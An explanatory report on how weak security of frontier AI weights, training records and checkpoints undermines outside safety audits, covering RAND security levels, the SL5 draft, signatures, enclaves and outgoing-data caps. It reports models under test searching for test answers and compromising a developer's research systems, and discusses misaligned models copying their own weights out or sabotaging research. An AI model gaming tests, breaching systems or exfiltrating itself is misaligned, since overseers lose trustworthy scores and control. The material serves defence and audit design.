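# Security of frontier AI training and model weights as a precondition for trustworthy audits

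## What an audit depends on, and how poor security can make it wrong

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Much of what affects the safety of those models happens out of public view, so customers, insurers and governments have begun turning to outside auditors. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that these four companies, along with Nvidia and SpaceX, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

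An auditor of frontier AI works mostly from computer files and from the people who can explain them. If someone copies, changes or swaps those files, even a careful auditor can reach a false conclusion, or a true one that stops being true a week later. A developer's security therefore limits what an auditor can reliably say about its models and records.

### Weights and the people who use them

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, then adjust them further until it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. The whole computation, with its data, code and settings, is called a training run. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run, partly so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. Customers use one of the later checkpoints.

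Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model and modify it. According to NTIA, the US government's agency for telecommunications and information policy, ordinary users send inputs and get outputs through a web page or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), without access to the weights.

Inside a developer, researchers start new training from existing weights, engineers tune them to run faster, and the servers that answer customers load complete copies. Partners hold some copies too. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it gave the weights of its unreleased models only to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights and found that they disagreed on how many people should have access. Some insisted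 on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. RAND itself thinks most work on a model does not require free access to the full weights, so a developer can put a restrictive software interface between its staff and the files.

A developer typically keeps several versions of a model, and an audit of one does not cover the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outside audits of frontier AI companies should work, lists what these versions can include: several checkpoints, variants with different later training, research models that never leave the company, previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and sometimes weights in a data centre that the customer controls.

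### Audits and their evidence

In a safety audit, outsiders examine a developer's claims about the risks of its models and the measures against them. In a security audit, they examine whether the developer protects its weights, training systems and records from theft and tampering. Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" to cover both. They define it as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They also propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, to rate how much confidence an audit can give.

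Safety assessments differ from security audits, and a team can do the first while taking the developer's security on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example of a safety assessment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside those companies pursue aims their developers did not intend, which is known as misalignment. Such an assessment relies on claims about security whether or not anybody audits them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes the security of model weights among the safeguards in its case that misalignment risk is low, so a reviewer who accepts the whole case also accepts a claim about security.

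Audit evidence is everything the auditor's conclusion rests on, including models, logs, test results, documents and interviews. METR (2026) lists the evidence used in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6. The public evidence was Anthropic's report, the system card (the document a developer publishes on a model's behaviour and risks), outside research, METR's measurements of how long a task the model can complete, and some preliminary test results. Anthropic also supplied non-public material, including a fuller version of the report. METR produced some of this evidence itself, but much of it came from Anthropic, and where the review relies on that evidence, it can be no better than Anthropic's own records.

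### Confidentiality, integrity, hashes and signatures

Confidentiality means that no unauthorised person obtains something. An employee who copies a checkpoint to a private drive breaches it, even though the original is unchanged. Integrity means that no unauthorised person alters something, so editing a test log to make a failure read as a pass breaches it even if nothing is stolen. Much of the best-known work on AI security concerns only confidentiality. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and noted that protecting a model's integrity also matters but was outside its scope. Its Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, therefore rate a developer by the strength of attacker it could probably prevent from stealing its weights.

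A hash, a common tool for checking integrity, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a checkpoint of several terabytes also changes its hash. An auditor who records a checkpoint's hash in March can therefore check in June whether a file is still that checkpoint, without keeping a copy of it.

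A provider can publish a hash of its weights without revealing them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to check how a provider adapts its private model for a customer, and it requires the provider to publish a hash of the base model before signing any contract. The paper also addresses the problem that the provider computes the hash and may not be trusted. Publishing early partly solves this, because a provider that does not yet know the customer cannot have tampered with the base model to target them, and cannot later swap in another model undetected. The hash does not show whether the base model was sound when the hash was made.

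A signer creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly that file. If an intruder replaces both a checkpoint and the hash recorded beside it, a hash check passes, but the signature check fails because the intruder does not have the developer's key. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes that systems that run models reject every unsigned file, which keeps each running model tied to the training process that produced it. However, a thief who has the key can sign anything. AI companies' discoveries in cryptography have also raised some concern about the mathematics behind signatures, though at the December meeting officials and the six companies repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat", The Jerusalem Post reports.

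### Three ways a security failure spoils a safety audit

Theft, tampering and the fear of leaks can each leave a competent safety audit unable to support its conclusions. Whether any particular model is dangerous is a separate question. Later sections test the claim about audits against the protections that developers have or could build.

Theft separates a model from many of its safeguards. Customers use a system that includes the weights, the developer's standing instructions for each conversation, filters on inputs and outputs, limits on the rate of use, and monitoring for abuse. An auditor might test whether this system will help somebody plan a cyberattack, find that the filters stop nearly every attempt, and report a low risk of misuse. If a thief later copies the weights, the filters stay on the developer's servers, and the thief can put the same requests to the model without them.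 Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may defend its public product well while leaving its weight storage comparatively exposed, and that after a theft the product's defences may not matter. Some safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse, are part of the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that an adversary with the weights could remove those too and redistribute an unconstrained version.

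Running a model from stolen weights costs far less than training one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model from stolen weights cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at the prices of the time. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. Neither leak overturned an auditor's finding, but they show that a developer cannot recover control of leaked weights. Monitoring also fails once copies have leaked, because it has to cover every running copy. For that reason *Mechanisms to Verify International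 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining weights to a few physical sites, under very strong security that another party can verify.

Some audit findings still hold after a model's weights are stolen. If the auditor switched off the filters, tried hard to get dangerous help from the model, and failed, that result also applies to the stolen copy, at least until the thief trains it further. Theft can invalidate findings that the model could do something dangerous but the developer's safeguards prevent it.

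Tampering with training can mislead an auditor about what the model is. An auditor cannot simply read a model's history from its weights, and repeating a frontier training run to check it would cost about as much as the original. The auditor therefore relies on records of which data and settings were used and how successive checkpoints scored. Suppose a developer reports that it removed documents about dangerous pathogens from the training data, and its inventory confirms this. If an intruder put some of them back after the inventory was drawn up, the auditor will wrongly describe the model as trained without them. Nobody has lied to the auditor, and interviewing staff would not help much, because they believe the inventory too.

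Swapping files has the same effect and takes less work, because the auditor then tests one checkpoint while customers get another. Brundage and colleagues note that a mismatch can also arise by accident, because developers keep many variants and keep changing the software around them. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, while AAL-2 requires the auditor to confirm that the model being examined is the one in use.

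The intruder can also be an AI model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under test searched for the test's solutions and compromised parts of the company's own research systems. When a model looks up the answers, its score no longer measures the skill the testers meant to measure, and an auditor who receives only the score cannot tell that this happened.

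Fear of leaks can undermine an audit even when no theft or tampering takes place. Deep access means showing outsiders things that competitors and foreign governments would like to have. For example, in September 2026 US agencies said that six China-based firms had run large campaigns to copy the capabilities of American models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). An auditor working through a restricted interface is unlikely to take terabytes of weights, but research insights are easier to leak. A separate RAND report on protecting these insights explains that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, which are also the places a good auditor wants to look. Brundage and colleagues add that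 developers who share an auditor may worry about what one of them learns from another.

A developer worried about security shows auditors less. How much this matters depends on who is denied access. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument from the company's internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Whatever the reason for the narrow access, reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent but cannot check the records behind it. The three reviewers said they expected different terms in future.

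The following month METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on far more information. Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It is hard to know whether METR would have reached the same conclusions from the public report alone.

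In the companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or spares the company embarrassment. METR could use the redacted evidence to reach its conclusions, but readers have to take its word that the evidence supports them. To help readers, METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

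## Choosing how strong the protection must be

A developer cannot protect its weights against everyone, so it has to decide which attackers it intends to stop, and an auditor needs to know which ones. A finding that the developer's filters prevent dangerous misuse might hold for years if only amateurs want the weights, but for much less time if a foreign intelligence service does.

### Listing the assets and the attackers

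A developer starts by listing what it has to protect. RAND put weights at the top, partly because they contain the results of everything expensive in training, and partly because they are easier to guard than most of an AI company's other assets. They fill terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice or stop. A model's architecture is harder to guard because many researchers need to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to remember. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had sole control of it.

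An audit depends on other assets as well as the weights. For each asset, the developer can ask what happens if somebody copies it and if somebody alters it.

| Asset | If an attacker copies it | If an attacker alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The attacker can run and modify the model without the developer's filters | Customers may use a different model from the one the auditor tested |
| Research code | A rival can train a comparable model sooner | Training runs or tests may not do what the records claim |
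| Training data | A rival saves the cost of collecting it | The model may learn behaviour that nobody intended |
| Keys for encryption and signing | The attacker can read protected files or sign false ones | The developer's systems may trust the attacker's files |
| Records of training and tests | Outsiders learn where the model is weak | The auditor may reach a false conclusion |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strongest protection on RAND's scale, also covers a model's outputs, because a rival can use them to train an imitation.

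The developer then lists who might attack. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank analysis of the sites where companies train frontier models, warns of capable states and sophisticated insiders. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as possible attackers, because a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. They treat such a model as an insider threat and expect many defences against spies to work against one, but their draft has no measures specific to AI models.

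Motives also affect the list. A criminal group would probably want something it can sell or hold to ransom. A state might want the model for itself, or might only want to stop a rival from getting ahead, which it could do by sabotaging a training run without stealing anything.

### RAND's attack categories and Security Levels

RAND's researchers collected 38 ways somebody might steal weights and sorted them into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, unusual routes into data or networks, unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (recruiting or pressuring people). They found evidence that attackers had already used most of the 38 successfully. They included a few others because experts thought them likely or knew of unpublicised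 cases.

Strong security in one category does little to offset weakness in another, so a developer with excellent encryption can still lose its weights to an engineer who takes a bribe.

The researchers also defined five classes of attacker, which they called operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each describes roughly how many people an operation can use, how skilled they are, and how much time and money it has. A Security Level is the protection a developer needs against the class of attacker with the same number.

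| Level | Attacker it should stop | The attacker is roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person working for several days with up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person working for several weeks with up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million |
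| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 people with varied skills working for a year with up to $10 million and state resources |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those bodies | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion |

The steps between security levels are uneven. Between SL4 and SL5, the staff of the attacker that a developer must withstand grows tenfold and the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold, so a developer at SL4 may still be a long way from SL5.

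To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed defences against a particular attack in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that attack. Eight attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer that worries only about criminals can leave out the defences against those eight.

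A Security Level describes how well a developer would withstand one kind of attacker, not how likely it is to get through a year without a theft. RAND's feasibility scores apply to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with many attempts. If each of twenty independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be about 64%. An auditor relying on a Security Level therefore also needs some idea of how many groups are attempting theft.

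The scale is also least certain for state attackers. RAND's experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 could do but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. RAND thought its estimates might well be too low, because such intruders usually go unnoticed for years and an agency can reuse tools it has already built at little extra cost. It also assumed the state was foreign. A developer would have a considerably harder time defending against its own government.

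Since RAND wrote its report, AI has changed what small groups can do. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that lone operators could now use AI to run hacking campaigns on a level with those of states (Riley, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, 2026). The same month, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). RAND's definitions still work because they compare an attacker's capability with that of a team of a certain size, rather than counting the actual people. But a developer that chose SL3 in 2024 to keep out criminals may now need SL4 to do so.

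For auditors, the bigger limitation is that the scale covers only theft, so a high Security Level is only indirect evidence that nobody has altered a model or its records.

### From RAND's top level to a draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is working out what a developer would have to build to reach RAND's top level. In May 2025, its co-lead described it in *Security* as a group of around 40 people (Thiergart, 2025). By March 2026, its technical side alone had 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators.

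The Task Force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to, even if they never do. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and chips with the right security features. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what is new.

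The threat model assumes an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with a thousand experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. The assumed victim is an AI company that is close to fully automating its own research and might get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A state that stole the model could use it to speed up its own AI research, which gives it a reason to spend up to $1 billion on the theft.

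The draft covers integrity and availability (authorised people can use something when they need it) as well as confidentiality, which makes it more useful to an auditor than RAND's scale. A developer that followed it would have to keep its weights on isolated networks and in guarded buildings, and screen outside data for signs of tampering before training on it.

The draft is still version 0.1, and it leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It also says that existing methods for spotting malicious training data are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so a company could follow the draft and still have a serious integrity problem.

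### What developers promise

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the old policy, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company made the change because it believes some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

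The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ greatly on security. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, an existing package of security controls and misuse filters. For models that could automate AI research, it again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, while promising that it will itself keep central logs of all critical AI development and pursue ambitious research projects on security. Some of Anthropic's other commitments apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

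Anthropic and the SL5 Task Force disagree about how strongly to protect a company whose models could do the work of its researchers. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, while the Task Force designed SL5 for this case. Anthropic's recommendation also seems to fall short of its own aim. It wants stolen weights to be of no significant help to anyone planning a catastrophe, "including those backed by top-tier states", but SL4 covers only the standard operations of such states, and a model that could automate AI research is an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Anthropic partly addresses this by saying that the level should depend on the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. SL4 might be enough if the leading states joined such a regime, but none exists yet.

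OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties its commitments to OpenAI's own thresholds. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. When it prepared for a model that might be Critical in hacking, OpenAI added monitoring of every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing, and said it would recommend security controls to the outside testers who run riskier evaluations.

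OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes the protection of weights in more detail. The company encrypts them in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. It also follows ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and undergoes SOC 2 evaluations, in which an outside accountant checks whether a company's controls work over a period of time. An auditor can check whether these controls exist, but will find it harder to work out which of RAND's attackers they would stop, because that depends on how well the controls work together.

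Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels in its own framework. In the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, criticised the company for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo pointed out that SL2 would not stop a cybercrime syndicate or an insider. The essay was more critical of OpenAI, for making no concrete security commitments about models that raise the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. OpenAI's 2026 framework partly addresses this criticism.

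### What the law requires

Several laws now cover the protection of weights but leave developers a lot of room to choose how strong it should be. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, each developer states which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, which are roughly the attackers at SL3.

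California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian law and the EU code.

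These rules give an auditor written claims to check, but the claims may not be ambitious enough, since a developer can comply without aiming for SL4 or SL5. The US standards agency NIST has also begun work on security guidance for AI data centres. Its draft contains recommendations and no new legal duties, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

### The December 2026 ratings

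On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below it. Its sources were two people who knew the results (Georgakopoulos, 2026, *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' defences, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

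Anthropic objected to how the newspaper described the assessments. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the company said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable. People outside a company cannot see all its defences, so they may rate its security too low, though they may also miss weaknesses and rate it too high. But Anthropic had already conceded much of the point. Mehta writes that the company acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not good enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and Faisal adds that it thought no frontier developer met that standard. The admission about insiders fits a rating just below SL3,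 because RAND's SL3 attackers can be insiders as well as criminal groups.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an earlier commentary, also put the frontier companies at about SL3. Together, the evidence is enough to conclude that neither company can promise to keep its weights from a capable state that is determined to get them. It is too limited to rank the two companies or to show exactly what either one lacks. An auditor who needs that detail would have to audit the company's security with inside access.

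The possibility that a state could steal the weights is enough to limit what a safety auditor can conclude, even if no theft has occurred. A statement such as "the safeguards keep misuse risk low" could reasonably cover ordinary customers and most criminals, but with security at SL3 it could not cover a state that might steal the weights.

### Distillation is different from stealing weights

Attackers can also get some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. RAND's list of 38 attacks includes distillation and model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a model from the outside. News reports often conflate distillation with weight theft. The US agencies' September 2026 warning about six China-based firms concerned distillation, so it is not evidence that any of those firms holds American weights.

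An auditor's test results about a model's abilities still apply to a stolen copy, but they may not carry over to a distilled model, which has its own weights. The distilled model may be weaker than the original and may not have learned to refuse the same requests, but nobody can tell from an audit of the original whether either is true.

Distillation also requires different defences. Even a perfectly guarded data centre would not stop a distiller, who can work through ordinary customer accounts. Developers have to look for suspicious patterns of use and limit or close the accounts behind them. SL5 therefore offers less protection for a model on public sale than for one that a company keeps to itself. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider the second kind, where the company can control who sees the outputs as well as who can reach the weights.

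People can also mistake unauthorised use of a model for theft of its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that the company had given a contractor. That is a serious lapse, but a developer that notices it can withdraw access, which it cannot do once weights are stolen.

### Weighing the case for SL5

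Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security if the decision is left to the market. A developer bears only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden change to its model, and one that spends heavily on security may lose ground to competitors that don't. He also warned in 2025 that if US national security came to depend on protecting these models from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it.

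Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and thinks the government would have to own them. Nobody has built one, so the figure is untested. Nevo suggests starting with small sites that run models but do not train them. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals, calls for a small pilot to find out whether advanced security is feasible and what it costs.

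Slower research could matter more to the companies. According to Mehta, Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can access. These measures could slow development because researchers who now start an experiment in minutes might have to wait for approval, and might find it harder to use outside software or share results with colleagues.

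Weak security can also slow research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement learning run and had not said when it would resume. The company had not finished reviewing the Hugging Face incident, in which models under test had compromised some of its research systems. A fair comparison would weigh the daily friction of strong security against occasional stops like this one, but nobody seems to have published one.

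Because SL5 is so expensive, both Nevo and the Task Force recommend preparing for it without necessarily adopting it yet. This is a sensible compromise for buildings and chips, which take a long time to acquire. But if a state steals the weights while the developer is still at SL3, moving the originals into an SL5 building later will not undo the theft. If somebody has tampered with a checkpoint, the developer may move the altered copy into the new building. To get the full benefit for a particular model, a developer would have to raise its security before training that model, and so before it knows for certain what the model can do.

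Few models need SL5. RAND left out models whose weights are not critical to secure, and there is no point in guarding weights that a developer has already published. The case for SL5 is strongest for a model that could automate AI research, because a state has the most to gain from stealing it and the developer may have no plans to sell it. For a less capable model, SL3 or SL4 may be reasonable if the auditor's conclusions do not depend on keeping out attackers stronger than the chosen level is designed to stop.

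Who should pay is a separate dispute. If Nevo is right that much of the harm from a theft would fall on people other than the developers, developers have little reason to buy the protection themselves. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wants the government to compel them to do so. According to Mehta, she told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to contribute as well, by giving companies classified assessments of the threats they face and access to specialists they could not otherwise hire.

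## Keeping weights inside the computing system

A computer has to load a model's weights to train or run the model, and anyone who fully controls that computer may be able to copy them. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping weights on fewer machines and limiting what leaves those machines. The SL5 draft, which aims at the top of RAND's scale, applies both measures extensively. A developer could build much of the draft's network design with existing equipment, though its researchers would work more slowly. The draft's requirements for AI chips go beyond what manufacturers now sell.

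### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

Thiergart and colleagues start with an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The developer uses it to train its most sensitive models and run them for its own staff. The network can cover several data centres and even an office in San Francisco, as long as every site meets the same physical standard. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic.

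Customers cannot reach a model on the air-gapped network. To sell access to it, a developer would have to put another copy of the weights on servers outside the network, where a thief could try to steal that copy instead.

The weight enclaves are isolated areas inside the network that hold the only systems with direct access to the weights. Training and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the calculations inside a model) happen in an enclave because both need the weights. Most other work needs only the model's answers, so an engineer in the wider network can send a question to the enclave and get text back without direct access to the weights.

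Each enclave must fit within a single facility. A developer may build several enclaves but may not link them directly by network. This rule is burdensome, as the discussion of outgoing data below explains, but it would help an auditor because the developer could list the few places where its most sensitive weights exist, and the auditor could visit them.

### Approved code and two-person approval

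An enclave runs only programs the developer has approved, whereas most computers run any program that isn't blocked. Staff test each program against the methods a state might use, then sign it cryptographically before installing it. Accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, would also check signatures, even on the small programs that carry out individual mathematical operations.

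This rule would affect researchers' daily work. Many of them type a few lines of code, look at the result and type a few more, and Thiergart and colleagues would ban all such interactive coding from enclaves. A researcher who wanted to try an idea on the weights would have to finish the program, submit it for testing and wait for a signature.

The rule would be unworkable for a company whose models write and run their own experiments, because people could not review so much code in advance. The draft therefore lets this code run on the wider network, in confined environments with few privileges and no direct access to the protected weights. An experiment that needs to change those weights would still have to go through the slow route.

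Allowing only approved code to run protects integrity more than any other control in the enclave. An intruder who cannot run a program there will find it much harder to alter a checkpoint. But a signature shows only that the program is the one the reviewers approved, so the enclave will still run a harmful change if they missed it.

Two people have to approve the most sensitive operations on weights or on the keys that protect them. At least one must be a custodian with the highest of the developer's five internal clearances. The developer can enforce joint approval by giving each person part of a secret, so neither can unlock the weights alone. NIST, whose catalogue the draft extends, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could be dangerous.

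Anthropic already uses a version of this control. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time. These requirements make one compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

However, a footnote in the same document limits what an auditor can infer from this. Anthropic did not design the ASL-3 package to stop "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. That includes everyone who might use the approval system. Two-party control probably makes theft by these people harder, but Anthropic did not promise that the package as a whole would stop them.

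*AI Security Priorities* warns against relying on an AI agent to give the second approval for access, which developers may be tempted to do because agents work quickly and at any hour. Two agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, and the same malicious input may fool both. An auditor who reads that two parties approve every access should therefore ask whether both are human.

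### Capping how fast data can leave

An intruder might get past all of these controls or recruit an insider. The draft's last network defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. An intruder who controlled the enclave's computers could not raise the limit through software, and the limit works even if nobody notices the theft. It would also slow a misaligned model trying to copy itself out of the enclave.

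A hypothetical model with 1 trillion weights (also called parameters), each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, the file would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, to leave the enclave. At 100 kilobytes per second, it would take about 231 days. The last column of the table shows how much ordinary text could leave under the same cap, assuming about 4 bytes per token.

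| Hypothetical cap on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Text that could leave each second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second | About 2.3 days | About 2.5 million tokens |
| 1 megabyte per second | About 23 days | About 250,000 tokens |
| 100 kilobytes per second | About 231 days | About 25,000 tokens |
| 10 kilobytes per second | About 6.3 years | About 2,500 tokens |

Whether 23 days is long enough depends on how quickly the developer would notice an intruder. RAND warned that state intruders often go unnoticed for years, so even 231 days may be too short. A cap of about 32 kilobytes per second would make the theft take two years. A smaller file takes proportionally less time to steal, so the developer should base the cap on the smallest copy still worth stealing. A model also loses value as newer ones appear, so a slow enough theft may not be worth finishing.

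Thiergart and colleagues say that the cap should depend on the size of the model and the attackers the developer expects, but they list the exact thresholds among their open questions. They also want developers to keep a running account of outgoing data and look for unusual traffic or hidden messages, with the cap as a backup in case this monitoring fails.

An auditor would want evidence that the cap works as described. In its catalogue, NIST already tells organisations to test whether data can get out. *AI Security Priorities* proposes going further with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system always obeys a stated rule. Engineers could try to prove that a piece of network equipment never lets out more than a set amount of data, whatever the computers behind it do. Such a proof would cover every case within its assumptions, not just the cases somebody had tested.

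### The assumption behind the cap

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave the system. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a developer needs other controls if it does not hold.

It clearly holds for a few hundred engineers asking questions. It is less certain for the company the draft describes, whose models do much of its research. Suppose 10,000 copies of the hypothetical model work at once and each writes 50 tokens per second. Together they would produce about 2 megabytes of text per second, and in less than 12 days they would write as much data as the weights contain. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second would let only a twentieth of this text leave the enclave, unless the developer compressed it.

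The draft describes several ways to reduce how much data leaves the enclave. A developer can move systems that need a lot of the model's output into the enclave, so that the output stays there. It can send out only the model's answer, without the intermediate reasoning, or combine many results into a summary. The strongest model could also write a short plan for an experiment, and a weaker model in the wider network could carry it out.

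These measures make the cap more practical, but they also give people outside the enclave less to examine. An investigator looking into a model's misbehaviour may want the reasoning that the developer removed to save bandwidth. The developer should keep those records inside the enclave, where authorised investigators could read them.

### The cost for training across several sites

Network equipment cannot easily distinguish a theft from a legitimate transfer of the same file. If a thief needs 23 days to copy 2 terabytes out of an enclave, an engineer sending a checkpoint of that size to another data centre needs 23 days too. For transfers that exceed the cap, the draft requires the developer to carry the data on encrypted drives. A courier who made the trip in a day would deliver the data about three weeks sooner than the network would.

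Couriers can handle an occasional checkpoint, but training one model at several sites is much harder. In the usual method, each site computes a correction to every weight, and the sites combine their corrections before taking the next step. If each correction also takes 2 bytes, a site training the hypothetical model has to send out 2 terabytes at each step. At 1 megabyte per second, a single exchange would take 23 days, and a training run normally needs many thousands of exchanges.

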